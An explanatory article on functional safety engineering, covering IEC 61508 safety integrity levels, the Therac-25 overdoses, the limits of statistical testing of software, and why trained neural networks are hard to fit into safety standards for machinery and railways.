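# Why functional safety became relevant to machine learning, and how AI changed the engineering of safe systems

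## What functional safety is, and what a learned component changes

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as an emergency stop on a machine or automatic braking in a car. A basic guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor that can overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Special insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to detect anything or act.

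The main reference for functional safety is IEC 61508, a general seven-part standard that dates from the move from relays to computers. Committees have since derived versions of it for process plants, machinery, railways and road vehicles. The second edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 2010, and voting on a third closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

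A hazard is a potential source of harm to people, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a washing machine to explain the difference between a hazard and a hazardous event. The rotating drum and the water are hazards, but they hurt nobody until someone opens the door while the machine is running, which is the hazardous event. Its consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

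A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. In a safe state, the hazard is under control. For the washing machine, the safe state is a stopped drum, and a lock that holds the door shut until the drum stops would be a safety function. Most factory equipment also has a safe state as simple as stopping, but an aircraft in flight does not.

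### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers start by looking for hazards in the equipment as it would be without any added protection. In the process industry they often do this in a workshop called a hazard and operability study, where people who design, run and maintain the plant go through it section by section. They pair a physical quantity, such as pressure, with a guideword, such as "more" or "no", and work out what could cause that deviation and what would follow. For "more pressure" in a vessel that separates gas from liquid, they might identify an outlet valve that closes when it should stay open as the cause, and an explosion as the result.

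Next they estimate the risk of each event, meaning how often it would happen and how bad it would be. The frequencies come from operating records, handbooks of failure rates and, often, expert judgement. They usually rate severity on a scale from minor injury to many deaths.

Then an authority, a company or society at large, depending on the sector, has to decide what risk is tolerable. This decision is not purely technical. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and often sets a limit ten times stricter for single events leading to such a loss. She concedes that these limits are hard to set because any figure above zero implies that some deaths are acceptable. British practice also requires that a risk inside the tolerable region be reduced further until the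 cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

If the risk is too high, engineers can reduce it in several ways. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the order of preference under IEC 61508: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Safety functions belong to the second step.

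The IEC guide gives an example of a finished requirement. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. Hazard analysis identifies the safety function, which is to cut power to the motor and apply the brake when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, so that the blade stops within one second. Risk assessment determines how certain engineers must be that this function will work. That depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The function and the required certainty both apply to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake. According to the guide, engineers must specify both fully before they design the system.

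### Safety integrity levels and a worked example

IEC 61508 grades the required certainty in four safety integrity levels (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. Each level has two numerical bands. One band limits the probability of failure per demand and applies to functions that act less than once a year on average, such as a pressure shutdown that may sit idle for years. The other limits the number of dangerous failures per hour and applies to functions that act more often or all the time.

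| Level | Functions used on demand: average probability of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate, Lundteigen notes, while many railway signalling functions meet it.

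Suppose that analysts expect a tank to exceed its design pressure once in 10 years, and that the company can tolerate this once in 5,000 years. The sum is short:

- frequency without the safety function: 1/10 = 0.1 per year
- tolerable frequency: 1/5,000 = 0.0002 per year
- highest acceptable probability of failure per demand: 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002

The function must therefore cut the frequency by a factor of 500, which means it may fail at most twice in a thousand demands. That failure probability, 0.002, falls in the SIL 2 band, but the specification needs to state the number as well as the level because the band alone is too loose. A function that fails eight times in a thousand demands is also within SIL 2, yet it would let the overpressure through once in 1,250 years, four times too often.

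Engineers can also divide the required risk reduction among several safeguards. If a mechanical relief valve on the same tank fails once in ten demands, the electronic function can have a failure probability as high as 0.02, which is SIL 1. This holds only if the two fail independently. When one cause, such as a blocked pipe, can disable both, multiplying their probabilities gives far too low a probability that both will fail.

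The level is also sensitive to the initial estimate of how often the overpressure occurs. If it actually happens every two years, the same limit requires a probability of failure on demand of at most 0.0004, which is SIL 3. Lundteigen does the calculation for a tank with an event every 5 years and a limit of one every 10,000 years. The risk must be reduced by a factor of 2,000, which is again SIL 3, and she points out that this includes no margin for uncertainty.

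### Building, checking and assessing

The requirements go into a safety requirements specification. In the process industry, this document states, among other things, the safe state, the expected rate of demands, the response time, the interval between tests and what the system must do when it detects an internal fault. The hardware design then has to meet both the target probability and rules on redundancy. One common arrangement has three sensors, any two of which can trigger the shutdown, so that one can fail without disabling the function. The redundancy rules exist because a calculation with optimistic failure rates can make an overly simple design appear to meet the target.

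Engineers specify software in a series of increasingly detailed documents. In an example from Lundteigen, the requirement that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure becomes a design that names one pressure transmitter, the input card channel that reads it, and the output that operates one valve. A reviewer can trace that output back to the hazard that made it necessary. Verification checks that each stage meets the specification it started from. Validation checks that the specified system is safe and fit for its use, ultimately by testing the installed equipment.

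People from outside the project then carry out a functional safety assessment. They interview staff and spot-check the main documents to judge whether the methods were suitable and the team overlooked anything. In the process industry one such assessment is mandatory before start-up, and others follow at intervals during operation. One or two assessors typically spend a few days preparing and a day or two on site, so they can check only a sample of the work and rely heavily on records that outsiders can follow.

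In many sectors the developer also presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects each safety claim to the analyses, calculations and test results behind it, and states the assumptions on which the claim depends.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety functions fail in two different ways. One is random hardware failure, in which a part fails physically at an unpredictable time, such as when a contact wears out or a valve sticks. Engineers can't predict when a particular valve will stick, but they can estimate a failure rate from a large number of similar valves in similar service and use it to calculate the probability of failure.

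If a shutdown valve sticks unnoticed about once in a million hours and staff test it once a year, the probability that it is stuck rises from close to zero just after a test to about 0.0088 just before the next one, 8,760 hours later. The average over the year is about half that, 0.0044, which is too high for the tank above. Testing every four months lowers the average to about 0.0015, because staff find a stuck valve sooner, even though it sticks just as often. This leaves 0.0005 for the sensor and the electronics.

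A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or procedure, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. An overview by the IEC (2022) describes a safety function that must open a valve within 2 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. If someone had typed 26 bar into the specification, every copy of the system would fail whenever the pressure reached 2.6 bar but stayed below 26, and a second identical channel would fail along with the first. No handbook gives a rate for such errors. How often they cause failures in service depends on how often the triggering conditions arise, and designers usually did not think of those conditions.

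Engineers therefore put most of their effort into preventing systematic failures. They review specifications, restrict programming languages to features they can check, control every change, and train the people involved. The level sets how strict these measures must be, as well as a numerical target. For example, IEC 61508 makes no recommendation on automated checking of error-prone language features at SIL 1 and SIL 2, but highly recommends it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. When a supplier describes software as suitable for SIL 3, this means that its developers worked in the way the standard prescribes for that level, not that anyone has measured one failure in several thousand demands.

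Some evidence suggests that this effort is well directed. The IEC overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was an error in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. About two thirds of the incidents therefore had a primary cause that was present before the equipment entered service. The percentages are rough because the study covered only 34 incidents, but specification errors were more than twice as common as the next cause, changes after commissioning.

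### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) found that neural networks are the usual kind in the research literature on safety-critical systems. Engineers often train these networks by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer. The machine with the blade, for instance, could have a camera instead of the switch on its cover, and the system would have to stop the blade when a hand came near.

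Engineers first collect many thousands of images of the machine, and people label each one "hand" or "no hand". The engineers also need a model, in this case a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. An image enters the model as a list of brightness values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these values by its own parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. The last unit produces a number between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means "hand". The parameters start out random, so the output is meaningless at first.

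Training changes the parameters until the outputs fit the labels. For this the engineers choose a loss function, which turns each error into a number. With a common choice, an image that does show a hand costs 1.20 if the network outputs 0.3, 0.51 if it outputs 0.6, and only 0.01 if it outputs 0.99 (the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the output). A training program takes a batch of images and computes, for every parameter, how the average loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. It then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

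new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the loss

After many thousands of these rounds, the engineers freeze the parameters and test the network on labelled images that were not used in training. If they accept the result, they put the network into use on new, unlabelled images. They also choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the brake engages when the network's output is above it. With a lower threshold, the system detects more hands but also stops the blade unnecessarily more often.

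If no image shows a hand in a dark glove, training has not prepared the network for one, though it may still get the answer right because a gloved hand resembles other hands. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that a network does not always learn perfectly even what the data contain, and it counts wrong labels among the main causes of error. It also warns that safety engineers use "validation" far more broadly than machine learning practitioners, who usually mean a check during training on whether the model has settled.

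Test results for such networks look modest beside the SIL table. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues contrast an accuracy of 99%, excellent for most uses of AI, with the rate of around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for the most critical systems. Errors per image can't be converted directly into failures per hour, because a camera that takes many similar images a second may miss the same hand in all of them or detect it in the next. But even if 1% is generously read as a probability of failure per demand, it is five times what the overpressure example allows.

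Systematic failures are the deeper difficulty, because preventing them depends on a written specification and a design that reviewers can trace back to it. Nobody has written down what a hand looks like for the camera. The choice of training images and the loss function take the place of that specification, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text explains, so when the network misses a hand, there may be no individual requirement at fault. Engineers can review the program that runs the network by established methods, because it is ordinary software. But the network's parameters determine whether it detects a hand, and in a large network these are too many and too entangled for a reviewer to read. Engineers also normally design each protective measure so that they can test it alone, whereas adding training images of gloved hands may change how the network responds to bare ones. A miss of this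 kind is still a systematic failure in the ordinary sense, because a network with frozen parameters normally gives the same wrong answer to the same image every time, and an identical second network would repeat it. Hardware failure rates do not cover such errors, and much of the usual discipline for preventing them requires documents that do not exist here. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into classes because how far other methods can fill this gap depends on the technology.

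## Computers replace relays: how IEC 61508 came about

Until the 1970s most automatic shutdown systems used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet holds closed. In a typical trip circuit the magnet's current runs through the pressure switches and emergency stop buttons. If any of them opens, a wire breaks or the power fails, the relay opens and the pump stops. The main dangerous failure is contacts welding together, and engineers know roughly how often this happens from experience with relays of the same type. They can go through such a circuit contact by contact and write down what each failure would cause.

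From the late 1970s manufacturers began to put microprocessors into machine controls, and later into shutdown systems. Process plants were slow to follow. Brazendale (1995), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that refinery operators had long used computers for ordinary control but had until recently relied on relief valves and relay trips for protection, because they doubted the computers' reliability. By 1995 computers were taking over emergency shutdown, burner management, and fire and gas systems. One advantage was that a programmable system could check its own critical parts far more often than a technician could.

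The early installations were often poor. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), whose text dates from when IEC 61508 was still a draft, lists inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for validating software, and documents that nobody had checked against the actual plant.

The methods for relays did not cover software, so better workmanship alone would not have been enough. A program does not wear out, so it has no failure rate to look up. The microprocessor that runs it can fail in more ways than anyone can list. Engineers also learn less from testing software than from testing a mechanical part. A beam that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, so one test at high load covers all the lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*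 that software has no such continuity. A program can respond correctly at 9 bar and at 10 bar and still fail at 9.5, or fail only when an operator presses a key at the wrong moment. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs either. Thirty on/off inputs have more than a billion combinations, which would take over three years to test at ten a second, even if the order of events made no difference.

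### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Only eleven machines were in use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

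The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that the beam current had to be about a hundred times higher than in electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The hazardous event was a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

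The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. Its computer was added for convenience, and the machine could run without it. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of that hardware and relied on software checks for many of the same functions. One programmer wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation. Several of its tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so one task could read a value while another was changing it. The outcome then depended on timing, and a machine could run for months without apparent trouble.

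AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They thought the computer could fail only through faulty hardware or random electrical disturbances. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure.

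The same way of thinking misled AECL after the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". It stopped so often that operators normally just pressed the key to proceed, and this operator did so until the machine locked after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. AECL looked for a broken part and suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. Although it could not reproduce the fault, it modified the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude.

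An independent consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a position sensor that did not depend on the computer, but AECL did not fit one at the time. More overdoses followed in Yakima, Washington, and in Tyler, Texas. The second Tyler accident, in April 1986, led to the discovery of a software fault. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

The older Therac-20 had related software faults, but they injured nobody because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, so this is not a clean experiment, but it strongly supports using protection that is independent of the software. When AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987, the design changes included hardware safeguards against software errors.

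### What went wrong in 34 other incidents

Therac-25 was unusual in that coding errors played a part. Most computer-related accidents, Leveson and Turner note, come from errors in the requirements, such as a condition that nobody had provided for. The 34 incidents mentioned in the first section, which come from HSE's booklet *Out of Control* (first published in 1995), show a similar pattern. Brazendale gives the full breakdown, from which the numbers of incidents follow:

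| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

In some of the specification cases, nobody had analysed the hazards of the equipment well enough. In others, nobody had considered how a critical failure of the control system would affect the specification.

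In one of the two installation cases, the mistake stayed hidden for six years. At a computer-controlled chemical plant, a reactor gas valve opened by itself, and the surge burst a vent line and released noxious gas. The valve was in working order, and neither the program nor an operator had commanded it to open. Investigators eventually found that an interface card was missing one ground connection. Without it, the card's electronic address was not unique, so the card responded to commands meant for another one. The connection had been missing since the system was commissioned, but the fault appeared only under a particular combination of plant states.

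With so few incidents, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 61% even if the sample were random, which it was not. HSE's *Out of control* (second edition, 2003) describes its cases as ones in which obvious defects could have been prevented, so it probably over-represents avoidable mistakes. The incidents also varied widely. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) mentions fatal crushing, microwave injury and the tilting of a drilling rig. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. There is better evidence that specification is a major source of failures, because Brazendale could also point to separate studies of software faults with the same result. Even a perfect test of the finished product against its specification will not reveal errors in the specification itself.

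### From national guidelines to an international standard

As early as 1981, HSE issued a booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, on how the approach to industrial safety would have to change, and in 1987 it published full guidelines on programmable electronic systems. Germany produced a draft standard, DIN VDE 0801, which the TÜV testing organisations used to certify programmable controllers for safety work. In the United States, the Instrument Society of America wrote a standard for the process industries, and a chemical engineers' body published guidelines.

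Responses to the British guidelines showed demand for one standard that any industry could use, and IEC began developing it as draft 1508. The national documents were already converging. The hardware part of the draft resembled the German standard, and the American standard was close to the draft but put less weight on safety management. IEC published the first parts of IEC 61508 in 1998 and the rest by 2000, and revised the series in 2010.

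The standard combined management rules with technical ones, which few standards did at the time. It set out a safety life cycle, running from the first concept until the equipment is taken out of use, to catch errors in specification and later modification. For hardware, the draft that Brazendale describes separated components with predictable failure modes and good failure data from those without, such as microprocessors. At SIL 2, for instance, components in the first group needed no backup, but a microprocessor without sufficient self-checking needed one so that the safety function would survive one fault.

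The draft's tables of software techniques highly recommended a modular structure at every level and coding standards from SIL 2 upwards. They highly recommended formal methods, which describe a program in mathematical notation so that engineers can prove properties of it, only at SIL 4. The draft also capped the reliability figures that engineers could claim, which Brazendale explains as a defence against "the numbers game". Engineers could not claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands for any single electronic safety system. Nor could they claim that an ordinary control system, developed without the standard, would trigger the protection system less than once in ten years, however good its record looked.

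Voting on the third edition closed in November 2026, but the edition had not appeared by early December. *Standards Development*, a page from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected date. The catalogue entry from IEC (2026) for the software part lists new requirements for development tools and for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. Developers now analyse how the software could fail when they design its architecture, where changes are cheaper, rather than at the final assessment. The scope of the first part also gains a clarification on AI. The third edition keeps the 1998 approach to software, which prescribes how developers work and does not rely on a measured failure rate.

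### How much failure-free running can show

Measuring the rate would seem the more direct way. The difficulty is the amount of running time it takes, which a short calculation shows. Suppose that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour, and that it has run for t hours without failing. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

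- probability of no failure in t hours: e^(−λt)
- set this equal to 0.05: λt = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
- upper bound on the rate: λ ≈ 3/t

To reach SIL 3, a function in continuous use must have fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, of running without a dangerous failure. A hundred copies running at once would need 34 years. If one such failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate after t hours rises from 3/t to about 4.7/t, and the total running time needed rises to about 5,400 years.

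The formula also applies to the earlier cases. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the Therac-25 software had been tested for 2,700 hours, and when they questioned him he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failures had occurred in that time, it would have supported a bound of only about one failure in 900 hours. The chemical plant with the missing connection ran for six years, or about 52,600 hours, before the valve opened. That supports a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which does not meet even SIL 1.

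These bounds are also generous, because they hold only if the test inputs resemble those in service, somebody notices every failure and nobody changes the program. Littlewood and Strigini stress the last point, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one. So, strictly, the count starts again after each repair.

They reach much the same limit with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure. Requirements this strict can still be reasonable. Even at the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour often quoted for critical aircraft systems, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has roughly a one in ten chance of at least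 one catastrophic failure.

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, and extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last.

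The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If they fail independently, two moderately reliable programs will almost never be wrong together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found many more joint failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are hard for everybody, so an input that one team's program handles wrongly is more likely to trip up another's. Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

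Functions that act rarely are an exception, because the limit applies to each demand rather than each hour. After n demands without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is about 3/n. The overpressure function in the first section, which may fail at most twice in a thousand demands, would need 1,500 successful trials, or 25 hours of testing if testers can simulate one demand a minute. At that rate, the 30,000 trials needed for the SIL 4 boundary of one failure in 10,000 demands would take three weeks. Butler and Finelli accept this method for slow systems that can be tested much faster than they run in service, but warn that slow systems tend to need longer for each input. The trials must also resemble real demands, including what the plant was doing beforehand.

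*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the second edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends such testing for validating software at SIL 4, even though the standard's guide to techniques says that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### If the measures do not prove a rate

These reasons explain why the standard prescribes development measures, but they do not show that the measures achieve the failure rate assigned to each SIL. Reviews and coding rules may well reduce errors, yet nobody has established that applying the measures listed for SIL 3 produces software with fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers quantify every other risk on the project.

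A development method's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next product. Suppose a method has met its target in all n past projects and nothing else is known about it. The probability that the next project will also meet the target is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. This also assumes that the ten earlier products are known to have met the target, which would take centuries of observation to confirm for very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that combining the track record with a long failure-free test increases confidence, but not dramatically.

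Defenders of the standard can accept most of this criticism. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the practical reason for relying on procedures was that no method of quantifying software failure had been widely accepted. The procedures target the stages where mistakes are known to arise, and removing a mistake from a specification makes the plant safer even if nobody knows how many remain. Engineers can also rely less on the software. If a mechanical interlock fails once in a thousand demands and shares no weakness with the program, a mediocre program behind it may be tolerable, and engineers can measure the interlock's failure rate.

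This argument supports the measures well but the number only weakly. It is strongest where a simple independent safeguard exists, as on the Therac-20. Where safety depends entirely on the software, as in some aircraft controls, Butler and Finelli see only two options, neither of them appealing. Engineers can accept a more modest reliability target or give up on demonstrating the target by experiment. IEC 61508 in effect takes the second option for software and keeps the calculated failure rates for hardware.

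Computers had already changed the discipline once, because software could injure people even when every part worked. The international standard that dealt with this new kind of failure came 17 years after HSE's first booklet. Engineers kept hazard analysis and the hardware calculations, but controlling specification and design became a large part of their work, and this is the part that a learned component undermines. Brazendale expected the framework to need extending again. In 1995, before the standard was finished, he listed fuzzy logic and expert systems, two AI techniques of the time, among the technologies it would have to cover next.

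## Railway software: learned functions advised against, AI tools allowed

By 2001, when Lisboa reviewed the field for HSE, engineers were using neural networks in medicine, process control and defence. In safety-critical work, most networks only supplied a reading or a warning, and a person decided what to do. Kurd and Kelly explain in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a larger role.

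One such advisory system was Questar, an instrument that tracked sleep and wakefulness from brain-wave recordings. Scoring a night by hand, in steps of 30 seconds, took about an hour. Questar's neural network did it in ten seconds, in steps of one second, and clinicians used the result as a diagnostic aid. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, describes how researchers at Aston University and assessors from Lloyd's Register used Questar to try out guidelines for assessing neural networks. The guidelines kept the two usual checks, that the development was controlled and that the product passed its tests. They also treated the training data as part of the program, under the same change control as other project documents. For safety-critical uses, Nabney and colleagues wanted a check during operation for inputs unlike the training data, because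 a network's output is unreliable for such inputs.

The assessors found Questar's testing thorough, with 7,200 samples compared against hand scoring. But the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and they had not asked clinicians how much harm each kind of error would do. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as "wakefulness" and had no specific check for them. In the second case study, a prototype that set ignition timing and fuel injection in car engines, the assessors had difficulty tracing design features back to requirements. Nabney and colleagues still concluded that a controlled development with proper tests should make a network about as checkable as conventional software. Two applications, one advisory and one unfinished, are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the researchers left the question of how a network could meet a SIL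 for later work.

Kurd and Kelly asked for more than good test results, because British defence practice expected a safety case to argue from analysis as well as from testing. They proposed four criteria:

- The network has learned the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning does not spoil what it already does correctly.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
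- It never produces a hazardous output.

A separate monitor that limits the output could help with the last of these. The first is harder, because an analyst would have to connect the network's parameters to a description of what it does, and a typical network spreads each function over many parameters. Using the network only to advise partly avoids the problem, since a clinician can discard an implausible sleep chart, but only if they recognize it as implausible.

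NASA gave a neural network a more active role in the early 2000s, in flight experiments with a modified F-15 fighter. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes the general arrangement, in which a conventionally designed controller stays in place and a neural network that receives the same sensor data modifies the controller's commands to the actuators. NASA wanted pilots to be able to fly normally after losing some control surfaces, for instance through battle damage, and to perform manoeuvres that the standard controls could not achieve. Engineers checked such controllers mainly by simulating large numbers of randomly chosen flight conditions. By the formula in the previous section, a million simulated flights without a failure would support a bound of about three failures per million flights, if the simulator resembles the aircraft. The experiments also had protection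 that a commercial product would lack, since a pilot was on board and the flights took place over thinly populated desert.

### The AI entry in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of techniques for software architecture. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers may still use it at those levels if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

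Many engineers read the row as advice against AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes it as a rule against any use of AI above SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further and teaches that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) also reads the row broadly. It lists properties that, according to a companion table in the standard, AI may make harder to achieve, including correctness with respect to the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test.

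In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland read the row more narrowly. They think it concerns a control system that uses AI to react to its own faults. Such a system would become unpredictable just when something had gone wrong. A network that performs the control function itself is a planned feature rather than a reaction to a fault, so in their view the row does not cover it.

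The standard's guide to techniques supports them on the wording. Its first edition (IEC, 2000) describes AI fault correction as a flexible way to react to possible hazards, with rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". That fits the expert systems of the 1980s, in which people wrote the rules, and one of the two references is a 1989 textbook on expert systems. A note refers readers to a warning that a safety system should normally discard faulty data rather than correct it, because it can repair only some errors properly. The next row in the table, also marked "not recommended", covers systems that rearrange themselves after a fault. The committee was apparently worried about improvised repairs and probably did not have trained networks in mind.

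Yet the narrow reading gives developers less freedom than it seems to. Whatever the AI row was meant to cover, the properties in the companion table are at least as hard to achieve for a trained network as for an expert system. Other rows apply to any safety software, and Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) goes through them one by one. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, works for the libraries that run a network but is harder to apply to the trained model. Formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application. The same text marks the AI row as under review for future editions.

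Braband and Schäbe therefore propose assessing a network as a statistical model instead and counting its errors against the numerical failure budget, which is not done for conventional software. Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement. Suppose one group is dangerous, its measurements follow a normal distribution, and the threshold lies three standard deviations from their mean. The classifier then misses 0.00135 of the dangerous objects. If the safety function may fail twice in a thousand demands, like the overpressure function in the first section, this leaves 0.00065 for the sensor and the valve. But developers have to estimate the mean and the spread from samples. If their threshold is wrong by half a standard deviation in the unsafe direction, the classifier misses 0.0062, about three times the whole budget.

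This makes the network's errors look like random hardware failures, but a frozen network repeats the same mistake on the same input, and only the arrival of difficult inputs is random. The calculation is therefore valid only while the inputs in service resemble those in the sample. A new camera or an unusual winter could invalidate it even if no hardware fails.

### Why training breaks the chain from requirement to code

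*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), written by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that the railway industry has so far used AI only where safety does not depend on it, such as predicting when track circuits and points will need maintenance. The requirements for safety functions are severe. On the Copenhagen Metro, door control is SIL 3, and the interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes, is SIL 4. The strict end of the SIL 4 band allows one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of operation.

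The European standard for railway software, EN 50716:2023, has a row called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so the argument over fault correction does not arise. The standard makes no recommendation at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, and advises against the technique for functions with a SIL. In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to clear up misunderstandings about this advice. The draft text in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* adds guidance but no new technical requirements. The committee considered AI standards for safety-critical work too immature to justify relaxing the advice. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and the catalogue lists 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

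The committee's main argument starts from the conventional process described in the first section, in which engineers break system requirements down step by step into components and check each step against the previous one.

Suppose a train's doors must stay locked while it is moving. The software requirement might be to withhold the release signal whenever the measured speed is above 3 km/h. One component compares the speed with that limit. Testers try 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 km/h and a lost speed signal, and can show that these tests exercise every branch of the component. A reviewer can trace the number 3 in the code back to the hazard of a passenger falling from a moving train.

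Now suppose a network must detect from a camera image whether a closing door has trapped someone. The system requirement is just as clear, but developers don't break it down further. They collect images and train the network, and no group of parameters corresponds to "coat caught in door" or "child's hand". The training images also probably don't represent everything the camera will see. The committee concludes that it is not easy to show how much of the function the tests have covered.

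Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help here. In a simple network, every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one image is enough to run practically all the code. A unit outputs zero when its total is negative, so testers could instead record which units each image switches on. But a network with only 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on/off combinations, and no test programme could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

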